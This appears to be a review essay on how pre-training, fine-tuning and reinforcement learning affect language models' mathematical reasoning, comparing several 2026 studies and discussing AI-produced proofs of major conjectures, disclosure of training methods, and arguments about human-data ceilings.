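Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on exercises generated by a program. The program creates a network of quantities, each calculated from others by simple arithmetic, and turns it into a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. The number of operations sets the difficulty. Because the program has the whole network, it can check each step, and a solution counts only if every required step and the answer are correct.

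In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given up to 128 attempts per problem, the model solved nearly all problems of this length, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then applied GRPO to copies of this model, training each copy on about 200,000 problems from a different range of difficulty.

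On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. On harder problems, training with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than any in the training set. When the training problems came from the easiest or the hardest range, rewards soon stopped rising.

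Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve only when pre-training has left room for improvement and the practice problems lie at the edge of the model's ability, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. The second condition would be expected from the arithmetic of GRPO.

However, a large gain from reinforcement learning does not mean that pre-training was good. In experiments that varied the share of harder problems in the pre-training text, the gain was largest, about 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations, when that share was 20%. With a larger share, reinforcement learning added less, but the final model was better.

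Another experiment measured how much of a new kind of problem the model must see in pre-training to learn to solve it through practice. The pre-training text contained zoo stories of every difficulty but only the simplest school stories, those with two operations. Practice then included both kinds equally, with up to 20 operations. When school stories made up 0.1% of the pre-training text or less, the model did not learn to solve them. At 1%, it learned to solve even the hardest, and its score at 128 attempts rose by up to 60 points.

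One percent of the text is still 100 million tokens, one for each of the model's parameters. The kind of example also mattered. In a related test, school stories again made up 0.1% of the text but covered every difficulty, and the model then learned to solve them well even when it practised only on zoo stories. A few complete solutions may therefore prepare the model better than the same amount of elementary material.

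### Imitation and practice at equal cost

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also compared mid-training with reinforcement learning for the same amount of computing. For a model with P parameters, ordinary training takes about 6P operations per token. In reinforcement learning, writing a token takes 2P, checking it against the reference model another 2P, and the update 6P, for a total of 10P. Practising on N problems with r attempts of length L therefore costs as much as ordinary training on

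T = (10/6) N r L = (5/3) N r L

tokens. One hundred steps with 1,024 problems each, six attempts per problem and up to 2,048 tokens per attempt correspond to about 2.1 billion tokens.

Most of the mid-training text consisted of solutions with 11 to 14 operations, the same range as the practice problems. Spending 80% of the computing on mid-training and 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best one-attempt accuracy on this range. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the reverse split was best. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on these harder problems.

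With a computing budget equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, however, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. In this setting, worked solutions mainly saved computing, because a model with enough practice learned to solve the longer problems without them. But the model already knew every operation, and the longer problems required no new ideas, so the experiment doesn't show that practice could replace a textbook on an unfamiliar subject.

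### Reinforcement learning before and after fine-tuning

Models are usually fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, and this order may affect the result. To test this, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies during training (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*). They applied reinforcement learning directly to some copies. They fine-tuned others on one worked solution per problem, then applied reinforcement learning on the same problems.

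After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. However, training from the earliest checkpoints was unreliable. Some runs failed while others that differed only in random seed succeeded, and the main results use the successful ones.

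The two routes affected variety differently. Direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Fine-tuning also raised both, with a large gain in pass@32. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the loss of variety in earlier work.

The fine-tuned model solved many more problems than its base model at 32 attempts, and reinforcement learning then reversed a little of that gain. From 10 billion tokens of pre-training on, all three routes reached a similar pass@32. The worked solutions seem to have reduced how much was left to discover during reinforcement learning. A model that has already seen a solution to each practice problem can earn its reward by using that solution more reliably, whereas one that has seen none has to find its own.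 Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used the same problems, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of fine-tuning in general from that of having seen these particular solutions.

The number of solutions per problem also mattered. The data set had about 23 for each problem, and fine-tuning on all of them gave higher scores at 8 and 32 attempts than direct reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning after this fine-tuning again lowered those scores, although it gave the best result with one attempt. Fine-tuning on many solutions per problem thus gives the model more variety to start with, but reinforcement learning still reduces that variety. Part of the benefit may come from having about 23 times as many examples.

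Fine-tuning also lowered scores on tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried both at once, at every step averaging an update from worked solutions with one from reinforcement learning. Among the methods that used one solution per problem, this combination had the highest pass@32 and preserved the model's other abilities, but its score with one attempt was lower than that of either method alone.

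On harder problems, from MATH, direct reinforcement learning remained behind fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning throughout. Using a model with four times as many parameters did not close the gap, but adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pre-training narrowed it considerably. More than 1 billion of these tokens were solutions to problems in the style of MATH, so the model still learned from example solutions, but during pre-training instead of fine-tuning.

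The study's main weakness is that it stops at 32 attempts. Yue and colleagues often saw base models catch up only with more attempts than that, so a higher pass@32 doesn't show that a trained model would stay ahead at 256. The base model's prompt also included eight worked examples, while the trained models' prompts had none, which makes the size of the improvement less certain.

### Shortcuts that the starting model almost never finds

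*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, from July 2026, looks for solutions that are practically absent before training. Its main task is a puzzle with strings of letters. Suppose the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a". Then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". A model that turns "bae" into "a" in one step has used a valid shortcut that is not one of the rules.

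A small network (roughly 40 million parameters, judging by its dimensions) was first trained on random chains of single steps, some of which lengthened a string and some of which shortened it. It was then trained by reinforcement learning to reduce a long string to the one letter from which a program had built it. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, which was too short for the step-by-step solutions to hard problems, so the model had to find shortcuts to solve them.

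With 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest level and 4 of 32 at the next two. It solved none of the 32 at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts became more common from about step 5,000 of training and outnumbered single steps only from about step 12,500. By the end, most of them were shortcuts the model had used earlier.

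The researchers compared this with a form of expert iteration. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. GRPO's use of failed attempts explains the difference. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and a certain kind of step occurs in a of the successful attempts and b of the failed ones. The advantages of all attempts that contain this step add up to

√(n(G − n)) × [a/n − b/(G − n)].

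If four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and three of the failures, the sum is 4 × (0.50 − 0.75) = −1, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Expert iteration trains the model only on the successes, so the model learns to copy the shortcut from the two that contain it.

Pre-training mattered here too. When the pre-training text rarely contained several shortening steps in a row, the model developed few shortcuts, even if it knew the individual rules and shortening steps were just as frequent overall.

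A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a general language model, and logic circuits made of gates such as AND and OR. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to remove one gate at a time. On circuits where this method fit within the 128-token limit, the fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40. On four harder levels, where the method exceeded the limit, the model rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the number solved within 16 attempts on these levels to 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40, and every step in these solutions was valid.

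The model also used a simplification that no training stage had demonstrated or required, applying it to seven of the nine circuits where it was possible. This simplification closely resembled two that the model had needed during practice. The model never used another simplification, which had a different structure and would have worked on 11 circuits.

These results are the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can make common the solutions that were almost absent before. But the problems were difficult because of the limit on length. Given more tokens, the starting model could probably have solved many of them slowly, with steps it already knew. It learned to compress a familiar procedure, much as mathematicians turn a repeated argument into a lemma. This is a smaller achievement than finding a new kind of argument.

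### A few teacher solutions at the edge

A developer could also reserve worked solutions for problems that the model rarely or never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To find such problems, they sampled up to 256 attempts at each training problem. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these hard problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the solutions before training it with GRPO. They repeated the procedure three times, and no model was trained on more than 103 of the stronger model's solutions in total.

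Reinforcement learning with a teacher raised the average score at 256 attempts on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 by 9.8 points over the base models, while reinforcement learning without a teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. The effects varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, training without a teacher reduced the score from 73.6% to 55.4%, while training with one raised it to 88.0%. For Qwen3-8B, training without a teacher did better than training with one on two of the three tests.

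It is unclear how much of the gain came from practice, because Cai and colleagues do not report results for a model that learned only from the teacher. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, distillation alone had widened the range of problems a model could solve.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored only 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt, below the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B base model. Qwen3-8B solved 23% of AIME 2024 within 256 attempts, but *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports that the base version of this model solved 68% of a set of 120 AIME problems within the same number of attempts. Perhaps responses hit the length limit or gave the answer in the wrong form, in which case some of the 9.8 points reflect better presentation. The scores with one attempt are even less reliable, since Cai and colleagues give both 63.9% and 46.1% for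 the same model on MATH-500.

### Which of the trained model's choices matter

*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, from October 2026, changes the base model's responses as they are being generated. Its main comparison is between Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with GRPO, on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. At each step, the researchers compared the two models' most probable next tokens. If the tokens matched, the base model continued as usual. If not, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice.

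The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the score with one attempt rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's own 19.3%. That is about 90% of the trained model's gain, with an uncertainty range of 77% to 109%. In a long response, 4% is still many decisions: in the successful responses the researchers examined most closely, the trained model changed the text about 240 times on average.

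They also tested simpler explanations of the gain:

| What the base model did | Score with one attempt |
|---|---|
| Responded as usual | 10.0% |
| Began every response with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Began with "Alright" and used its own most probable token where the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places | 4.5% |
| Used the trained model's tokens where the models disagreed | 18.4% |

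One opening word recovered about a third of the gain, so part of what the model learns from reinforcement learning is very simple. Most of the rest depended on the trained model's particular choices. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule to copy the trained model's habit was harmful. In the closely examined responses, about three quarters of the changes were ordinary words, and only about 3% were openings, pauses or similar signs of reflection.

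The researchers also tried a sampling method that favours whole responses to which the base model assigns high probability. On MATH-500 it recovered 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and on AIME it did no better than always choosing the most probable token. Making already probable responses more frequent therefore doesn't reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning, even though that effect is often described as "sharpening" the base model.

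With more attempts, the trained model lost its lead, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted:

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Both writing together | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The combination kept nearly all the accuracy and more of the variety. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response, with the odds set to match the combination's score at one attempt, reached only 61.5% at 256 attempts. The better choices therefore don't have to come with a loss of variety. However, the combination has to run both models for every token, and its lead over the base model at 256 attempts could be due to chance. The experiment shows where in a response the trained model's advantage lies, but not whether any of the better choices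 were new to the base model.

### Whether the results fit together

The six studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Setting | Main finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Public models, 7 to 32 billion parameters; up to 1,024 attempts | Base models overtake trained ones at large k | Unknown pre-training text, short training |
| Zhang, Neubig and Yue | 100 million parameters, synthetic arithmetic; 128 attempts | Practice just beyond the model's ability extends it | Harder problems need no new ideas |
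| Bansal and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, mainly school problems; 32 attempts | Pass@32 rises with direct practice and slips when practice follows fine-tuning | Few attempts |
| *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge* | 40 million and 4 billion parameters, puzzles; 1,024 attempts before training, 16 after | Practice finds valid shortcuts that were almost absent | A length limit creates the difficulty |
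| Cai and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion parameters, competition problems; 256 attempts | A few teacher solutions with practice raise pass@256 | Teacher's share unknown, low starting scores |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | Mainly 4 billion parameters, AIME; 256 attempts | About 4% of tokens recover about 90% of the gain | Shows where the gain lies, not whether it is new |

Differences in what the models had already been trained on explain much of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue got the same result as Yue and colleagues when they tested their model on the kind of problem covered in its earlier training, and the opposite result when they tested it on problems just beyond that. The letter and circuit puzzles were also beyond what the starting model could do within the length limit, whereas the Qwen models had already been trained on a great deal of competition mathematics.

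Coverage is not a complete explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B failed on almost a third of the olympiad-level problems and still gained nothing there at 256 attempts. The choice of practice problems may explain this. Yue and colleagues used a fixed set of 2,000 problems with 8 rollouts each, which would rarely have produced a success on many of them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue chose about 200,000 problems at the right difficulty. This explanation is still a guess, because nobody has yet run the olympiad experiment with a practice set of that size and quality.

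Bansal and colleagues' conclusion about fine-tuning fits the other results less well. Yue and colleagues and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* both applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in mathematics, and the trained models still lost their lead, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause. The number of attempts probably explains most of the conflict. The trained model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still led by more than 8 points at 64 attempts, so it would also have counted as a success in a test that stopped at 32.

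The circuit experiment gives another reason to doubt that fine-tuning is what limits a model. In that experiment, reinforcement learning came after fine-tuning and still made many more problems solvable. The fine-tuning had taught single steps but no complete solutions of the kind that reinforcement learning later rewarded. Fine-tuning that teaches the elements of a subject may therefore leave more for reinforcement learning to find than fine-tuning that already teaches the model to solve the practice problems, although the second kind gives better results at the start.

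Longer training helped in some studies and hurt in another. In the letter puzzle, shortcuts appeared only after thousands of steps, and larger budgets favoured reinforcement learning on the hardest arithmetic problems. In the run by Yue and colleagues, extra training reduced the number of problems the model could solve when given many attempts. That run repeated a small set of problems about 29 times, so the decline could have come from the repetition, the longer training, or both.

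None of the six studies combines known pre-training text with real mathematics beyond school and competition level. In the controlled experiments where practice extended the range of problems a model could solve, the model's earlier training had already included every elementary step, and often several steps in sequence. Testing whether practice can also supply a missing concept would require a concept that appears nowhere in the model's training text, which is hard to arrange for a model trained on most of the web.

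## Results beyond human level and what they show about the training

In 2026, language models went well beyond the problems in these experiments and proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. It is hard to judge training methods from such results, because people use the word "superhuman" for very different achievements and developers have disclosed little about the training behind the most impressive ones.

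### Three meanings of "superhuman"

A system can do work that experts could also do, only faster or more cheaply. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that its language model Claude had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026) reports. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof runs to 129 pages. Claude needed 11 days and limited human guidance to produce 13 million lines of Lean, a job expected to take years, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. Claude had a correct proof to follow, and Anthropic describes the checking as new, not the mathematics.

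A system can also outscore nearly everyone who takes the same test. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100% at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. Since nobody can score above the maximum, the contest can't show whether a system is better than those seven.

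Finally, a system can solve a problem that nobody had solved. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that they can. A fluid that starts at rest and is driven only by a smooth force can form a vortex that spirals inwards ever faster while its energy stays finite. This settles one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

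On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. This conjecture from 1859 is about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Lean's community certified it the next day. A second, independently written program also checked all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the proof depends on and found no errors (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

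### What the developers disclosed about training

For its work on Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its strongest public model at the time. The company had been training the internal model since August 28, four days before that work began, and switched the agents to a further trained version during the run. Four days is very little time to train a large model from scratch, so this training probably started from an existing model. OpenAI does not say which model that was or how it did the training, and it does not mention expert data or reinforcement learning.

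In August 2026, Anthropic reported an earlier result in which an unreleased version of Claude raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. That announcement also omits the base model, expert data and reinforcement learning, though it covers the prompts, the number of tokens and the papers that Claude built on. For the proof of the hypothesis itself, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's letter at length. The quoted passages describe the mathematics and the collaboration, but not how Anthropic trained Claude.

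The perfect Olympiad scores don't show how Huawei and Xiaohongshu trained their systems either. NVIDIA published its training method, but its system scored well below perfect.

In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (May 2026) wrote that many advances came from general-purpose models "without any special mathematical training". These models differ in this way from specialised provers such as AlphaProof, but their developers may still have paid for mathematical data from experts through companies such as Mercor.

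### Computing at the time of use

A model can also solve a hard problem because its developer runs it on an enormous scale. About 10,000 agents worked at once to resolve Navier–Stokes, and they produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person would work full-time in 440 years. The real total is lower, because OpenAI moved many agents to this problem only after nearly 100 others had spent about 50 hours solving a related one.

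OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they attempted. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

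With so many agents, a model can succeed even if each agent is very unlikely to. If 10,000 agents worked independently and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, at least one would find it 63% of the time. The result is therefore closer to pass@10,000 than to pass@1, and Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning stopped helping at far fewer attempts. The comparison is loose because the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while they worked on Navier–Stokes, so unlike independent attempts, they could build on each other's progress.

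Computing on this scale can't explain every result of 2026. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra took about an hour in July to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks. Claude's August result took 31 million output tokens, about one four-thousandth of what OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes.

### Human direction

People also steered the systems, to very different degrees:

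| Result in 2026 | Effort | Human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle double cover conjecture (July) | About an hour | A prompt to spend at least eight hours on it |
| Bound on the zeta function's zeros (August) | 31 million output tokens | Encouragement from a non-mathematician |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | 130 billion output tokens | Researchers chose the versions of the problem, moved agents and passed ideas between groups |
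| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Repeated work over weeks or months | A specialist chose the line of attack |

For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. It also tried easier problems. When the agents solved one about fluids without viscosity, which obey the Euler equations, the researchers moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the solution to the Euler problem. They later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others, including the group that went on to find the proof.

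OpenAI was also guided by a rumour that someone had just solved two Millennium problems. Willison suggests such a rumour may be enough to trigger a costly search, much as news of an unpatched software flaw helps attackers find it. The rumour was wrong, because Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes.

Alpöge's own guidance on the Riemann hypothesis was more mathematical. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and found the right setting for trying them on the real problem. Claude then worked out much of the rest. One difficulty was that an older argument, by Stepanov, relies on counting how many times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The plan was to imitate this count with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn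 one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted this guided work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Williams gives the number as 706. On either count, current models can often find new proofs without an expert's help, although an expert may still have been decisive for the Riemann hypothesis. If so, expert knowledge entered through the prompt instead of the training data, and the training alone had achieved less than the result suggests.

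Anthropic's August result required a different sort of help, in the form of encouragement. Claude tried 650 ideas without success, and its output expressed doubt that it could make progress. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned this pessimism from training text about how hard open problems are. If so, Claude had learned by imitation to give up where people had given up, and a few words in the prompt were enough to correct this.

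### What the systems took from published mathematics

The Navier–Stokes proof depends heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, or layers, so that the total breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer used a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so the method did not meet the Millennium problem's requirements. OpenAI's agents and the team of Alpöge and Buckmaster both overcame this obstacle.

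The proof was a major step, but it used an approach that people had already found and most specialists were not pursuing. The model may have learned of this approach in training, or the agents may have read about it during the run, since they could search a stored copy of the internet. In either case, the proof used published papers, the most ordinary kind of expert data.

Claude's August result similarly combined recent work by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to a number theorist whose remarks Torres summarises. Part of the proof's starting point was newer, since the timeline in Alpöge's letter begins with an OpenAI announcement from October 6, 2026, six weeks before the proof was finished.

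A proof can use published ideas without being routine. Castelvecchi describes a 1966 problem by Paul Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. People who had tried to solve it first translated it into probability theory. ChatGPT left it in its original form and found an unexpected proof. A model that had only learned to agree with the specialists would have been more likely to start with probability too. But a language model samples its approaches, so it may sometimes take a rare one without special training.

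### The dispute over users' drafts

Buckmaster and Alpöge worked on fluid equations for almost a year with help from Claude and Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. They made their breakthrough on August 15, 2026, nearly two weeks before OpenAI began training the model that resolved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether that model had access to their sessions or had trained on them. According to the account Willison quotes, OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data. Buckmaster asked again about training and "did not get an answer".

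OpenAI said in a public statement that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It said de-identified data from the two mathematicians' work with its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" the possibility. It added that its proof differs significantly from theirs, and that the two Euler results differ because only one involves an external force. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that the approaches appeared to be different, which Buckmaster disputes, according to Live Science.

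Going by the dates, the drafts could have influenced the model, but nothing published shows that they did. Even a close resemblance between the proofs would be weak evidence, because both teams built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. OpenAI could search its training data for the drafts and publish what it finds. Willison points out that users don't know what it means in practice when a company uses their data to improve its models.

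Whether a developer trained on specialists' working sessions matters for understanding the training method as well as for assigning credit. Sessions in which two specialists develop and correct a proof over many months would record the false starts that published papers leave out. A developer that trained on such sessions would have expert data of a quality it could hardly buy, and the resulting model might appear to have needed little help from experts.

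### What the results imply about the two stages

These results show that a model first trained on human writing can prove more than people have proved. They don't show that reinforcement learning made this possible. Most developers of strong mathematical models use reinforcement learning, and it would explain why the models can work for hours and correct their mistakes. But a better base model, new expert data or the use of ten thousand agents could each have been the reason the Navier–Stokes attempt succeeded.

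To separate these explanations, a developer would have to run the same agents with the model from before reinforcement learning, or with a version trained without purchased expert data. OpenAI came close to this comparison when it switched to a version with more training partway through, but it doesn't say what effect the switch had.

The results also do not support training a model without human mathematics, the way AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games. The Navier–Stokes proof, the bound on the zeta function's zeros and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis all build on work by mathematicians. These results are strong evidence that a model can go beyond the human work it starts from, but they reveal almost nothing about how much of that work it needs.

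### Whether human data sets a ceiling

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), by the research group Forethought, examines a more careful version of the ceiling argument. It is about AI systems that take over AI research, but much of its reasoning applies to mathematics. It defines a "human-quality ceiling" as the best data that one could easily get from human experts or from things people have built.

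Until a model matches the best human work, its developer can improve the training data by filtering out bad web pages, paying experts to demonstrate their work, or having a model rebuild software that people wrote. Beyond that level, no better human examples exist, so the model has to construct better demonstrations than any it has seen, for example by thinking about each one for a long time, and set itself tasks that go beyond existing human work.

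Forethought replies that reinforcement learning already produces solutions better than an expert's. People can build tasks that allow this because it is easier to pose a difficult problem and check the answer than to solve it. Mathematics is the clearest case, since Lean can check a proof that no person could have written. Once a model finds such a proof, a developer can train the next model on it.

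Forethought still expects progress to be slower above the ceiling, because constructing good data costs more than extracting it. As a rough comparison from mathematics, a training task written by people usually costs $200 to $2,000, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost $6.5 million at public prices. But Claude's August result would have cost only about $1,550 at the same price per token.

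Forethought describes a further obstacle, which it calls a paradigm tax. Models learned today's techniques from millions of articles, tutorials and examples, and a new technique has none of these. A write-up helps only a little, because models need far more examples than people do. A model could write the missing examples itself, but that takes computing power, and models often learn less from such data than from human writing.

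The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how this could happen in mathematics. Alpöge released only Lean code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, a 265-page draft from two days after the announcement, reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that it does not prove. Until someone explains the new ideas, a later model will have to learn them from one enormous proof, without a textbook.

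Forethought concludes that the lack of human data would delay progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 7.5 months, and each is still faster than the last. This depends on the proportional slowdown staying the same. If each advance instead took 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times as long, respectively, they would take 18, 18 and about 17 months, and the acceleration would almost disappear. Forethought's reason for a constant slowdown is that every advance beyond human level lacks human data equally, but nobody has measured the slowdown.

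Recent progress in mathematics suggests that the ceiling on human data has not slowed models much so far. In May 2026, Castelvecchi wrote that current models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said that the company's internal models already did better and might reach ten pages soon, but that a hundred pages was beyond them for now. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six months later. Forethought notes that its predicted slowdown is probably small if progress has continued in areas where the data is already close to the best that people can supply. However, the use of more computing power when running the models may have hidden some of the slowdown.

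### Proving theorems and asking questions

People chose all the problems these systems worked on. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026) that proof is only one part of mathematics, and not the most important, since someone also has to decide what to prove. A single line of a journal can hold more possible statements than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that worked through them all, proving a theorem every microsecond, would almost never reach an interesting one.

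Ord also tries to measure how much a good question contributes. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the eventual theorem except one bit, the answer. If the theorem takes 200 bits to state, the question already contains 199 of them. This helps explain why finding a question is hard, but it doesn't measure the work of answering, which took 130 billion tokens for the Navier–Stokes question.

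Ord places the invention of new fields, such as probability theory or the geometry of curved spaces, above asking questions. These fields gave mathematicians the concepts to ask questions they could not have stated before. The key ideas behind the new geometries were simple enough to explain to Euclid in an afternoon, yet no one thought of them for two thousand years. Ord claims only that there is very little evidence on whether AI can do such work.

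In November 2026, Patel replied that AI systems had solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions or found new fields, so a great deal is possible without those abilities. Patel concedes most of what Ord said about mathematics itself, agreeing that inventing group theory matters more to it than settling one conjecture. They disagree about what follows for AI research, where Patel thinks developers mainly need methods that work and can do without a new theory.

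The line between proving theorems and building theory may not be sharp. According to Williams, Terence Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. It is too early to tell how much of either the proof contains. If a hard theorem requires a new concept, rewarding a proof indirectly rewards inventing the concept. Similarly, in the letter-puzzle experiment, a length limit led a model to develop shortcuts that nobody had shown it.

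Neither imitation nor reinforcement learning directly rewards asking good questions. Imitation teaches a model to write questions that resemble published ones, which may give it some sense of which questions are good. But the loss gives a fruitful conjecture no more weight than a forgotten one, and papers rarely explain why the author chose a question. Reinforcement learning usually starts after someone has supplied the problem. *Absolute Zero* rewards a model for setting tasks, and AlphaProof generates variants of a given problem to help solve it, but these methods favour tasks that are useful for practice, so a tedious calculation of the right difficulty would serve as well as a deep question.

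Ord observes that this skill has no good training data or verifiable reward. Developers could ask mathematicians to grade questions and train a judge on the grades, as DeepSeek did for proofs. But Lean can't confirm that a question is valuable the way it can confirm that a proof is correct, and the mathematics that a question leads to may take decades to appear. The judge would reward whatever today's mathematicians find interesting, so human judgment could still limit how good models become at this skill, unlike at proof.
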